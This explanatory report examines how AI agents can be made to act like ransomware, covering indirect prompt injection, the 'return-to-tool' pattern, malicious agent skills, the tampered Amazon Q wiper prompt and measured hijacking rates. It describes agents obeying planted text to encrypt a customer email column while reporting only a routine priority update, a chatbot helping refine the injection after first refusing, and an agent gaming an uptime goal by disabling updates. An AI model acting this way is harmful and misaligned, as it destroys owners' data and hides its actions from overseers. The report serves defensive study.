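# Ransomware-like behaviour by AI agents: encryption of user data and theft of credentials

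## What ransomware does and how an AI agent could do the same

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's data, making it unreadable without a secret key, and demands payment for restoring access. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, where it chooses an action, carries it out through software tools, and reads the result before choosing the next one. People give agents the passwords and keys to their files, databases and mailboxes so that the agents can work there. An agent with that access can do most of what ransomware does. It can make data unreadable to its owner and copy out credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that authorise their holder to act on a system. Sometimes a criminal runs the agent, sometimes an outsider takes over somebody else's agent, and sometimes the agent does the damage by mistake, with no attacker involved.

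### From entry to demand

A classic attack begins when the attacker gets a program onto the victim's machine. According to *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025), attackers usually do this by sending a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a file or a link, or by exploiting a flaw in software. This stage is not unique to ransomware, as *Ransomware Risk Management* (Souppaya, Barker and colleagues, 2026), a guide for the US standards agency NIST, points out. The program then runs with the permissions of the account that opened it. It searches for valuable files, encrypts them, overwrites the originals and leaves a note with a price and contact details. Many groups steal a copy of the data before encrypting it. The victim's managers have to choose between paying, in the hope that the attackers keep their word, and restoring the systems themselves.

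The scheme only works if the files can be decrypted with a key that the victim can't recover alone. An attacker who deletes the files can't offer to restore them, and a victim who can recover the key has no reason to pay for it.

### From posted disks to double extortion

One of the first attempts failed for the second reason. In December 1989 someone posted several thousand floppy disks from London to computer users in Europe, Africa and Australia. Virus Bulletin (1990), a British journal on computer viruses, reported that the sender had obtained a magazine's subscriber list by deception. The disk offered a questionnaire about AIDS, and the program became known as the AIDS Trojan. (A Trojan is a program that does something its user is unaware of.) Its installer printed an invoice for "leasing" the software, payable to a post office box in Panama. The program then did nothing visible while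 it counted how often the machine restarted. At about 90 restarts it scrambled the names of the files on the hard disk, hid the files, filled the free space and displayed a message that the lease had expired.

The managers of the magazine whose list the sender had misused asked Jim Bates, a regular contributor to Virus Bulletin, to analyse the program. He found that it scrambled the names of files but not their contents. The program contained the fixed tables it used for the scrambling, so Bates could read them and write a second program to restore the names. Some later accounts overstate the damage by saying that the Trojan encrypted the whole hard drive. Virus Bulletin reported in its March issue that Joseph Popp, an American, had been arrested on charges of blackmail.

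*Cryptovirology* (Young and Yung, 1996) identified public-key cryptography as what the Trojan had lacked. The paper starts from a symmetry between a virus writer and a victim who can freeze the virus and read everything in it. If the virus contains the means of undoing the damage, the victim can use it too. If the virus has destroyed the information for good, its writer cannot restore it either. Young and Yung proved that this symmetry holds as long as both sides have unlimited computing power, but public-key cryptography breaks it on ordinary computers. Anyone with the public key can encrypt data, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. A virus that carries only the public key can therefore lock data so that the virus writer can unlock it but the victim cannot, even after reading every line of the virus. In practice, the virus encrypts the files by a faster method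 with a newly generated secret key, then encrypts that key with the public one (hybrid encryption). The secret key is different for each victim, so the key one victim buys is useless to the next.

They also built a test virus for Macintosh computers, which took up less than 7 kilobytes and finished its attack in 12 seconds. It demanded a file instead of money, and used a checksum, a short number computed from the file, to detect whether the victim had sent an altered copy. Young and Yung acknowledged that a victim with a fresh backup would not need the attacker's help. They also warned that if operating systems came with strong ciphers built in, viruses would be smaller and faster, and their writers would not need to understand cryptography. Those ciphers are now standard on the machines and databases where agents work.

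Two decades later, Young and Yung (2017) recalled in *Cryptovirology: The Birth, Neglect, and Explosion of Ransomware* that some listeners had thought the attack pointless because it gained a criminal no more than deleting the hard drive would. Others had been sure no victim would pay. By 2017, ransomware was bringing in an estimated $1 billion a year, and the WannaCry worm had locked more than 200,000 computers in over 150 countries.

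Victims with backups can restore encrypted data without paying a ransom. From late 2019, criminals added a threat that backups don't protect against, by copying the data before encrypting it and threatening to publish it. Check Point Research, part of a security company, counts the November 2019 attack on Allied Universal, an American security staffing firm, among the first published cases of this "double extortion". Allied Universal refused to pay the 300 bitcoin that the operators of the Maze ransomware demanded. Criminals had threatened to publish data before, but Sophos, another security company, credits Maze with being among the first to do so publicly. Descriptions of ransomware now ordinarily include data theft, as the one by Souppaya and colleagues does.

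### Wipers and credential stealers

A wiper is malware that destroys data with no means of recovery, even if its ransom note promises one. To the victim it may look the same as ransomware, since both leave files that will not open, but only with ransomware does a working key exist. Young and Yung made the same distinction between a reversible denial of access and permanent deletion. Paying the operator of a wiper therefore does not recover the data.

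Malware that steals credentials leaves the user's data readable. Young and Yung describe the older kind, Trojans that record keystrokes or network traffic and save the passwords in a hidden file for the attacker to collect. Such theft works best when nobody notices it, whereas a ransomware operator has to tell the victim about the attack. Souppaya and colleagues distinguish ransomware from covert theft for later sale because ransomware threatens an immediate and known impact on the business. Double extortion combines encryption with data theft. The law also blurs the distinction between them. Young and Yung noted in 2017 that the US health department treats patient records encrypted by ransomware as breached even when no data has been copied out, because the attacker has taken control of them.

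### Why an agent holds its user's keys

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes an agent as a language model connected to external tools, data sources, a memory and some way of planning. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to use, an agent takes a goal, such as keeping a server running with minimal downtime, and acts on it without waiting for a person at every step.

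An agent that handles customer support tickets might read a new ticket, query the customer database, write a reply and close the ticket. Each query and each write is a tool call, a request by the agent to another program. The database accepts queries only from programs that have been authenticated, so the organisation gives the agent a credential, either its own or its user's. Having a person approve every call would defeat the purpose of using an agent, so the agent's access tends to be broad and long-lasting. The Directorate's examples of broad access are a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only one person's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

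A ransomware crew has to break in, obtain permissions and find the valuable files. An AI agent's owner has already given it access, permissions and a way to find those files, and often an encryption function and an outgoing mail account as well, so an attacker only has to instruct the agent to misuse them.

### Instructions hidden in data

Such an instruction can come from outside through indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads while working and the agent follows them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and showed that an attacker with no access to the system could plant text where the model was likely to retrieve it. People had previously assumed that an attacker had to type into the model. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack against Microsoft's Bing chat and code-completion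 tools.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's software that asks a model to score CVs. One applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, so part of the applicant's data acts as an instruction.

The same confusion between data and commands makes SQL injection possible. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately. But a language model receives the recruiter's request and the applicant's CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the untrusted parts and train the model to give them less weight, which makes attacks less likely to succeed. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate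 the vulnerability completely.

### The confused deputy

The underlying fault predates language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, in a system directory. Engineers had given the compiler permission to write to that directory so it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records with its debugging output.

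Hardy concluded that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", the user who started it and the licence it held, and could not specify which it was using for a given write. The obvious fixes were inadequate. Checking for the billing file's name would leave every other sensitive file in the directory exposed, while banning writes to the whole directory would block people who had good reason to write there. The engineers added a way for the compiler to switch between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without one for the billing file could not direct the output there.

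An agent that obeys planted text is a deputy of this kind, because it uses its owner's authority to carry out a stranger's orders. The large difference, according to David C, is that programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", because nothing in the text it reads reliably shows whose authority is behind each sentence. Hardy's remedy, capabilities, can still restrict which files a confused agent can reach, but it cannot stop the agent from ruining the files it needs for its work.

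The Australian Signals Directorate describes how this might happen in a company. An organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one of the agent's minor tools and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. In the logs, this looks like the trusted agent's normal work, which delays discovery.

### Who intends the harm

Hardy never says whether the user at Tymshare meant to destroy the billing records. They were destroyed either way, but intention matters a good deal for preventing similar cases, and it separates the three routes by which an agent can come to behave like ransomware.

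A criminal who uses an agent to attack someone intends the harm, even without controlling each step. Raz and colleagues built a prototype in which the program on the victim's machine carries only plain-language requests. A model writes the malicious code while the program runs and decides what to do next. The attacker gives up control once the program starts.

When an outsider hijacks an agent, only the outsider intends the harm, not the agent's owner, users or developers. Park's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, written for the security company Trend Micro in 2026, describes a demonstration in which instructions hidden in a support ticket lead an agent to encrypt every customer's email address in a database so that only the attacker can decrypt them. No malicious program reaches the machine. A scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate is a borderline case because the culprit is an insider.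 Someone who is not in the privileged IT group asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because it has permission to. As in Park's demonstration, a person without the necessary authority uses the agent's permissions to cause harm.

A misdirected agent can cause harm that nobody intended. The Directorate gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and turns off security updates because they require reboots. This is called specification gaming, where an agent satisfies the literal wording of its goal but defeats its purpose. Vague instructions can also lead to damage without specification gaming. The uptime example is hypothetical and involves updates rather than encrypted files, but the same pattern applies to any agent that can change data.

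Intention here means a person's intention. An agent's written reasoning may include a harmful step as a means to finishing its task. Whether the model meant to take that step is debatable, but the answer does not affect the sorting.

### Four questions for judging a case

When data becomes unreadable and an agent was at work nearby, four questions sort out what has happened:

1. Can the owner still read the data?
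2. Who holds the key?
3. Is there a demand?
4. Did anyone intend the harm?

In ordinary ransomware, an attacker encrypts the owner's files without consent, holds the key and demands payment. A wiper may also make a demand, but nobody holds the key. The AIDS Trojan had a culprit and a demand, but the key was on the victim's own disk.

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to "secure" a folder of client records. The agent reasonably takes this as a request for encryption. It generates a random key, encrypts each file, deletes the readable originals and reports that the folder is secure. The key existed only in the memory of a program that has since closed, so the bookkeeper cannot read the records unless there is a backup. Nobody meant any harm or is asking for money, but the folder is in the state a wiper would have left it in. In one respect the bookkeeper is worse off than a ransomware victim,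 because there is nobody to negotiate with for the key.

Small changes to the story change who can decrypt the files. If the agent's log recorded the key, the bookkeeper could find it there and decrypt them. Victims of the One-Half virus, which Young and Yung describe, could also recover their files, because the virus stored its key inside itself. If instead a document in the folder contained planted instructions and an outsider's public key, the agent's operations on the files might look almost identical, but the outsider would hold the private key and would probably make a demand.

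What the owner can recover depends on where the key is, while the ransom demand and the intention behind the attack help investigators work out whom to look for. A ransom note is poor evidence that a key exists, since the operator of a wiper can write one too. With stolen credentials, the owner can still read everything, so the question is who else now has a copy.

### How the routes compare with classic malware

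Security products were designed for attackers who had to run code on the victim's machine, so they watch for new processes, new files and unusual requests to the operating system. A hijacked agent may produce none of these because it works through approved tools with its own credentials. Park concludes that conventional monitoring has nothing unusual to flag. That conclusion is fair for monitors that check permissions, but too strong for monitors that inspect the data, which could easily detect a column of email addresses turning into ciphertext.

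| | Classic malware | Attacker-run agent | Hijacked agent | Misdirected agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code delivered | A finished malicious program | Varies; in the prototype by Raz and colleagues, a program carrying plain-language prompts, from which a model writes the harmful code | None; only text in a ticket, email or document | None |
| Permissions used | Those of the account that opened the program, plus any that the attacker captures later | Those of the compromised account | The agent's own, which its owner granted | The agent's own, which its owner granted |
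| Who decides each step | The programmer in advance, or a criminal at a keyboard | The model, within the criminal's instructions | The model, following the outsider's planted text | The model, pursuing the user's task |
| What is left to detect | Known program signatures, new processes and files, unusual system requests | Traffic to a language model, unless it runs locally; bulk reading and rewriting of files. Signatures help little, because the code differs from run to run | Tool calls that look routine one by one; the planted text; data that changes in bulk or leaves for an odd destination | Tool calls and the agent's log; bulk changes or deletions. There is no planted text or outside address to find |

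## How outsiders turn an agent against its user

To hijack an agent, an outsider has to control something the agent reads or runs. This might be a few sentences in a support ticket, an add-on the user installs, or the agent's own software. An attacker who tampers with less leaves less for a security product to find.

### Planted text

Anyone can fill in a support form, send an email or publish a web page, so an attacker can use any of these to put instructions in front of an agent. The attacker controls only the text, but an agent that follows the instructions acts with the permissions it has for its normal work.

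Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, built 41 such situations for a public hacking competition. In one of them, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. A marketing email in the inbox contains instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. In other scenarios, attackers hide the instructions in code comments, customer reviews or advertisements. The harmful action always resembles what the agent is already doing, so it doesn't look out of place.

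A coding agent is a more useful target because it can run commands on the developer's computer. *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a security bulletin from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, covers two of the company's coding tools. If a developer had a chat session open and the agent accessed a malicious file, certain commands could run without anyone confirming them. In some cases, invisible characters could disguise the commands.

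An attacker doesn't need to pick a victim. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it.

### Return-to-tool

Park uses the term "return-to-tool" for attacks in which planted text makes an agent call its approved tools against the person or organisation it serves. It is a kind of indirect prompt injection, and the term refers to what the agent does with its tools once the text has reached the model. The name alludes to return-oriented programming, an older technique in which attackers who cannot bring their own code into a program string together fragments of code already there. Here the fragments are the agent's tools, and the planted text determines the order in which the agent calls them.

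Park uses this to explain why three common defences miss the attack. A web firewall checks incoming traffic for hostile patterns, but a support ticket is ordinary prose. A container isolates the agent and its database from the rest of the machine, but the attack takes place between the agent and its own tools. Role-based permissions limit which tables an agent can open, but Park objects that they don't limit which rows. That is true of ordinary table permissions, but PostgreSQL, the database in Park's example, can also restrict rows. This only helps if the database can identify which customer the agent is working for, which it can't do when the agent uses one service account for all customers.

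### The passport test

TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, the next instalment of the Trend Micro series, applies return-to-tool to identity checks at a bank. (Later sections cover its other two cases, in which a support ticket leads an agent to encrypt a database column or leak login tokens.) The researchers built a replica of the system a bank might use for new customers. A customer uploads a picture of a passport, and character-recognition software turns it into text. An agent then picks out the name, date of birth, document number and other fields, writes them to a database, and shows them to the customer to confirm.

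A customer of this system can upload a document and view one record, but the agent can read and change every record. TrendAI's researchers put text in the passport image that was worded like a routine processing note and asked for other people's details. The agent looked up other customers' recent passport records and copied them into the "authority" field of the attacker's record, which the attacker could then read on the confirmation page. The planted text did not name any tools, so the agent worked out which ones to call. The stolen data left through a page the bank had built for customers, so a monitor that checks for connections to unfamiliar addresses would not have detected the theft.

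A text that works might stop working after the next model update, so the researchers tested how widespread the weakness was. They had agents write 200 different texts and tried each one on 13 models from vendors including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, for a total of 2,600 runs. Most of the major vendors had at least one model that leaked some or all of the requested data in response to at least one text.

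This result is good evidence that the problem is not confined to one company's models, but it shows little about how often an attack would succeed or which model is safest. The test ran each text only once on each model, and models' answers vary between runs, so it cannot distinguish a text that always works from one that works occasionally. A generator produced the 200 texts, and nobody knows how closely they resemble what criminals would write. Getting at least one of 200 texts to work is also easy for an attacker. If each attempt independently had only a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 87%. TrendAI presents the test as showing the breadth of the problem, not as a ranking of models.

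### Malicious skills

A skill is a package of written instructions, and often scripts, that an agent uses to do a particular task. An attacker who writes a malicious skill controls both. The agent reads the instructions as guidance that its user chose to install, and the scripts run with the user's access to files and the network.

In December 2025, Cherny demonstrated such an attack for the security company Cato Networks (*From Productivity Boost to Ransomware Nightmare*, 2025). Cherny took a skill for making animated GIFs that Anthropic had published and added a small function that looked like a finishing step for the image but downloaded and ran a script from elsewhere. Claude asked for approval and displayed the skill's code, which looked harmless. The script was downloaded later and never went through the approval screen. On a test machine, it fetched MedusaLocker, a real ransomware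 program, which encrypted the files without any further prompt. According to Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware* (2025), Cherny had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where in the skill to put the change.

Anthropic replied that it designed skills to run code, that it warns users before they run one, and that users are responsible for running only skills they trust. Cherny accepts that skills have to run code. She objects to how much a single approval covers, because the user agrees to what is on the screen but the skill can then download programs and change files without further approval.

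Both points are fair, but the demonstration is closer to an ordinary Trojan than to the passport attack. Any GIF program with the same hidden function could have done the same damage. MedusaLocker did the encrypting, not the agent, and it is a known program that runs on the machine, so security software had a chance of detecting it. The skill adds a new reason for people to trust a download, and an approval screen that may reassure them more than it should.

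Within a few months, criminals were distributing malicious skills through ClawHub, the marketplace for the AI agent OpenClaw. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced the marketplace's history through the first half of 2026. In early February, Bitdefender reported that about 17% of the skills it had analysed from the platform's first weeks carried malicious code. Koi Security documented 341 malicious skills. Many contained instructions saying that the agent had to complete a preliminary step before the skill would work, and that step downloaded malware. Trend Micro confirmed that some delivered the Atomic stealer, which takes credentials from Macs. Another group of skills sent the private keys of cryptocurrency wallets to the attacker through Telegram. Some also set up a scheduled task that kept the attacker connected after the user removed the skill.

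ClawHub responded by scanning skills before people could download them. Between February and May, Unit 42 nevertheless found five malicious skills that the scanners had not blocked. Two posed as assistants for stock traders and installed credential stealers on Macs. Both used the same kind of false preliminary step as more than 300 of the earlier skills, and the marketplace's scan had passed one of the two. A third carried the Atomic stealer and included 22 megabytes of padding, which made it too large for many scanners to process. Of the other two, one steered financial advice towards its author's affiliate links and the other pooled agents' cryptocurrency in a token scheme. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. These counts measure how many malicious skills were available and are weak evidence of how many people lost data.

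A scanner that looks for harmful code can also miss a malicious skill that contains none. ThreatDown's *GachiLoader adopts AI skill lure* describes an OpenClaw skill whose only purpose was to persuade the user to download and run Windows malware. The attacker deceived the user, and used the agent mainly as a lure.

### Tampered software

An attacker can also change the agent before it reaches the user, as happened in July 2025 to the Amazon Q extension for Visual Studio Code, a program for writing software. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), someone claiming responsibility said they had submitted a proposed change to the extension's public code on 13 July and received administrator credentials. The tampered version, 1.84.0, came out on 17 July. People had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch,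 though that figure does not show how many received this version.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the breach to an access token in the system that builds the extension. The token's excessively broad permissions let the attacker add code to the project, and the release process included that code automatically. The code contained instructions for the agent. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that these instructions described the task as a clean-up and told the agent to delete the developer's local files, cloud storage, servers and user accounts. Coding agents often have the credentials to do all of this because developers use them to manage the same resources.

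The code contained a syntax error and did not run. AWS found no changes to its services or to customers' systems, revoked the token, and replaced the release with version 1.85.0. The attacker's mistake protected customers, but it also left unknown whether the agent would have obeyed and acted as a wiper, destroying data.

### Measured hijacking rates

The US government's AI Safety Institute published tests of agent hijacking in January 2025. After it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it collaborated on the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models. An attempt counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in most scenarios, concealed it from the user. The attackers succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's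 Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These figures depend on what counts as an attempt. Contestants could try a text and look at the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The published rates count successes as a share of all tries, which gives 3% overall. As a share of the 67,634 submissions, the figure is about 13%. Contestants could also see the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger, which a real attacker usually would not. However, they could not adapt over several turns. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of real-world rates.

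Newer models resist attacks of this kind better. Anthropic had the security company Gray Swan test Claude Fable 5.1 against 1,804 attacks drawn from such competitions for the model's September 2026 system card, the document that accompanies its release. The chance of a successful hijack was 0.1% with one try and 1.0% with 15. With 15 tries, the chance was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

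Those attacks were fixed in advance, but Anthropic also reports results for Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios. The figures below are for models with extended reasoning on. The last column shows results with Anthropic's probes, which inspect tool output before the model acts on it.

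| Model | Earlier attacker: successful attempts | Earlier attacker: scenarios broken | Stronger attacker: successful attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios broken | Stronger attacker, with probes: successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% |
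| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% |

Opus 5 resisted about 97% of hijacking attempts by one attacker but 9% of those by a stronger one in the same scenarios. The hijacking rate therefore depends on both the model and the attacker. Anthropic thinks the stronger attacker had an unrealistic advantage, because Gray Swan trained it on the scenarios it would face.

When a request to Fable 5.1 triggers a filter for dangerous cybersecurity requests, the product passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was easier to hijack. Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in these two coding tests went through the older model. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself in the first test, or on the 2,826 in the second. Fable 5.1 may be very hard to hijack, or the filter may have already diverted the most dangerous attacks.

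### Why repeated attempts matter

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

At *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this comes to 63%. If *p* is halved, the attacker can make up for it with about twice as many tries. At *p* = 0.1%, a thousand tries again give 63%. Anyone can submit tickets through a support form at almost no cost, so a failure rate that would be excellent for a spam filter may be too high for an agent that can alter a customer database.

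Real attempts are not independent, however. Some agents and tasks are much easier to attack than others, so the formula overstates the risk when *p* is an average. Suppose attacks never work on half of all agents and work 2% of the time on the other half. The average success rate is 1%, but after 100 tries on each agent the attacker has succeeded against only 43% of them. Measurements show the same effect. VentureBeat reports that 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical interface without safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of a breach would pass 99% by the 24th try, but the measured figure after 200 tries was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a constrained coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded. Similarly, the earlier version of Shade succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts on Fable 5.1, but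 never in nine of the 40 scenarios.

The attacker can also benefit when attempts aren't independent, because a text that has worked once is far more likely to work again than an untried one is to work. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they came from, at least half succeeded again, even though under 2% of the original attempts on any Claude model had succeeded. They also took 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and ran them on the other models, where they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. One template, with small changes of wording, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and a single contestant had submitted every version of it. An attacker can therefore search for a working text on a test copy and send the victim only that text, so the victim would see one ticket instead of hundreds.

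An attacker who has to search against the live system risks detection with each failed ticket, since the victim may notice it and can block the account that sent it. The formula leaves this out as well. It can show that a low success rate per attempt can add up, but it should not be used to forecast how long a particular agent will resist attacks.

### Whether better training will solve it

There is good evidence that training helps. The attacks that Dziemian and colleagues collected succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Resistance also varies widely between developers, even for models of similar ability, which suggests that the developers' methods matter. The Decoder reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 in a browser failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September,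 gives results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. If this continued, hijacking might succeed too rarely to be worth attempting.

Good scores have not held up well against new attacks. The Decoder reported a 2.0% failure rate for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark after 15 tries. Anthropic's September figures, which covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, put it at 4.8%. The testing conditions had also changed, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase. Without its safeguards, Opus 5 gave in at least once in seven of 110 separate browser scenarios. The jump from 2.68% to 90.93% against the stronger Shade is harder to explain away. Newer or larger models do not always resist attacks better, since Sonnet 5 withstood Shade far better than Opus 5 did.

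TrendAI argues that the flaw lies in the design of the whole system, and that any agent is exposed while it reads an attacker's text and has tools that can reach valuable data. Dziemian and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from attacks that worked on many models. Developers train their models in similar ways, however, so the shared weakness could come from training instead. David C argues more convincingly that a language model has no separate channel for commands, so it has to infer which parts of its input to follow. Training makes it better at this but can't guarantee that it will handle untested text correctly. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

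Some defences add checks around the model instead of changing its training. Anthropic's "auto mode" combines the probes with a second filter that blocks dangerous tool calls. With both running, no attack on Opus 5 or Fable 5.1 succeeded in the 110 browser scenarios. Anthropic argues that an attacker would have to defeat the two layers independently. But independence does not hold for repeated attempts, and it may not hold here either, because a text that gets past one filter might well get past the other.

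On present evidence, system design is a safer basis than training or filters for deciding what an agent may access. Training and filters can make a hijack much less likely and are worth using. But their success rates were measured against attackers who have already been tested, and the damage from an attack that gets through depends on the agent's permissions. If a bank's passport agent could open only the current customer's record, the bank would not have to rely on the model to protect other customers' records. Designs that separate instructions from data add further protection by limiting what planted text can make the agent do.

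## How an agent's ordinary tools can encrypt data

Databases, operating systems and cloud storage all include encryption functions to protect data from thieves. An agent that can call these functions can encrypt any data it has permission to change. To recover the data, the owner then needs access to the key or an unencrypted copy.

### Hybrid encryption

Let *M* be the contents of a file. A program generates a random secret key *K* and uses it to turn *M* into ciphertext *C*:

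C = E_K(M)

The same key decrypts the file, so the program encrypts *K* as well, using the attacker's public key *pk*:

W = E_pk(K)

It stores *W* beside *C* and erases *K* and *M*. The attacker uses the private key that matches *pk* to recover *K* from *W*, then uses *K* to recover *M* from *C*. The victim can read *pk*, *W* and *C* but cannot work out *K* from them. Guessing *K* is also impractical, because a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values and a computer testing a trillion per second would need about 10^19 years to try them all.

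Encrypting *M* directly with the public key would have the same effect in principle, but public-key encryption is slow and suits only short messages such as *K*, which is typically 16 or 32 bytes long however large the file is.

Legitimate software does the same thing. The PostgreSQL manual page *pgcrypto* describes two ways the database's encryption extension can encrypt a value. With a public key, the extension encrypts the value using a new random key, then encrypts that key with the public key. With a password, it normally computes the encryption key from the password, so anyone who learns the password can decrypt the value. An attacker who uses a password has less leverage over the victim, because the password has to pass through the victim's own database.

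### Four conditions for lasting harm

An agent that encrypts data causes a lasting loss only if all of these are true:

1. **Write access.** The agent can overwrite or delete the original data.
2. **An encryption function.** The agent has one, or can install or write one.
3. **A key beyond the owner's reach.** Someone else holds it, or nobody does.
4. **No surviving clean copy.** The owner has no backup, earlier version or duplicate to restore.

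An agent sometimes has more write access than the owner believes. TrendAI found that a popular database tool advertised as read-only also accepted writes. An agent can usually get an encryption function too. Any account with the right to create new objects in a PostgreSQL database can install the pgcrypto encryption extension if the server has it available, and a coding agent can write a short encryption program.

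An owner who can find the key or restore a copy still suffers an outage in the meantime.

### A support ticket that encrypted a database

In July 2026, TrendAI published a test in which a support ticket led an agent to encrypt customer records. The agent's job was to read new tickets in a PostgreSQL database and assign each a priority. It ran on OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and reached the database through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A scheduled task started it regularly, and nobody reviewed its actions beforehand. Its database account could both read and change records.

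The researchers submitted a ticket through the public support form, with instructions and a passphrase in the description. When the agent read the ticket, it installed pgcrypto and replaced every address in the customer table's email column with ciphertext. It then set the ticket's priority and reported that it had updated the latest ticket with priority 3, without mentioning the encryption. The agent's owner had given it standing instructions not to explain database operations.

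The researchers chose the email column because customers used their email addresses to log in and to receive password resets and notifications. All three stopped working as soon as the update took effect. TrendAI describes no ransom demand or theft of the addresses, so the test covers only the encryption stage of a ransomware attack.

The agent used encryption functions that came with the database, and no malware reached the system. It issued every command from its own account, so the audit log would show the agent's name rather than the attacker's. This is the return-to-tool pattern, in which planted text makes an agent use its approved tools against its owner.

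The attack worked with six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. TrendAI also reproduced it on Claude Code and on an agent built with OpenAI's development kit, so the weakness was not specific to OpenCode. TrendAI gives no success rates, so it is unclear how often each model would follow the ticket.

The ticket went through seven versions. ChatGPT first refused the request, flagging it as a possible attack, but later helped with the wording and the database details. TrendAI estimates that a skilled attacker would have needed hours to get those details right without the model, and minutes with its help.

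To set priorities, the agent needed to change only one column of the ticket table, but its account could also rewrite customer records and install extensions. TrendAI calls the agent's write access legitimate, and the database did permit every command. If the account had lacked permission to change the customer table, the email addresses would have remained intact even after the same model read the same ticket.

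### What newer models would do

The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since trained their models to resist planted instructions. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III*, published in August 2026, reports results only for these six. It argues that each generation of models fixes particular vulnerabilities but leaves this type of attack possible.

The best available evidence on newer models comes from more general tests, such as Gray Swan's benchmark. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, the scenarios in Gray Swan's competitions include destroying data, compromising systems, stealing private data and making unintended payments. The published scores average over all of these, so they don't include a separate rate for encrypting a database.

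Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results for several models released in 2026. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, at that point the most resistant non-Anthropic model. The rates for the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were 20.0% (Sol), 30.4% (Terra) and 43.9% (Luna). A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time.

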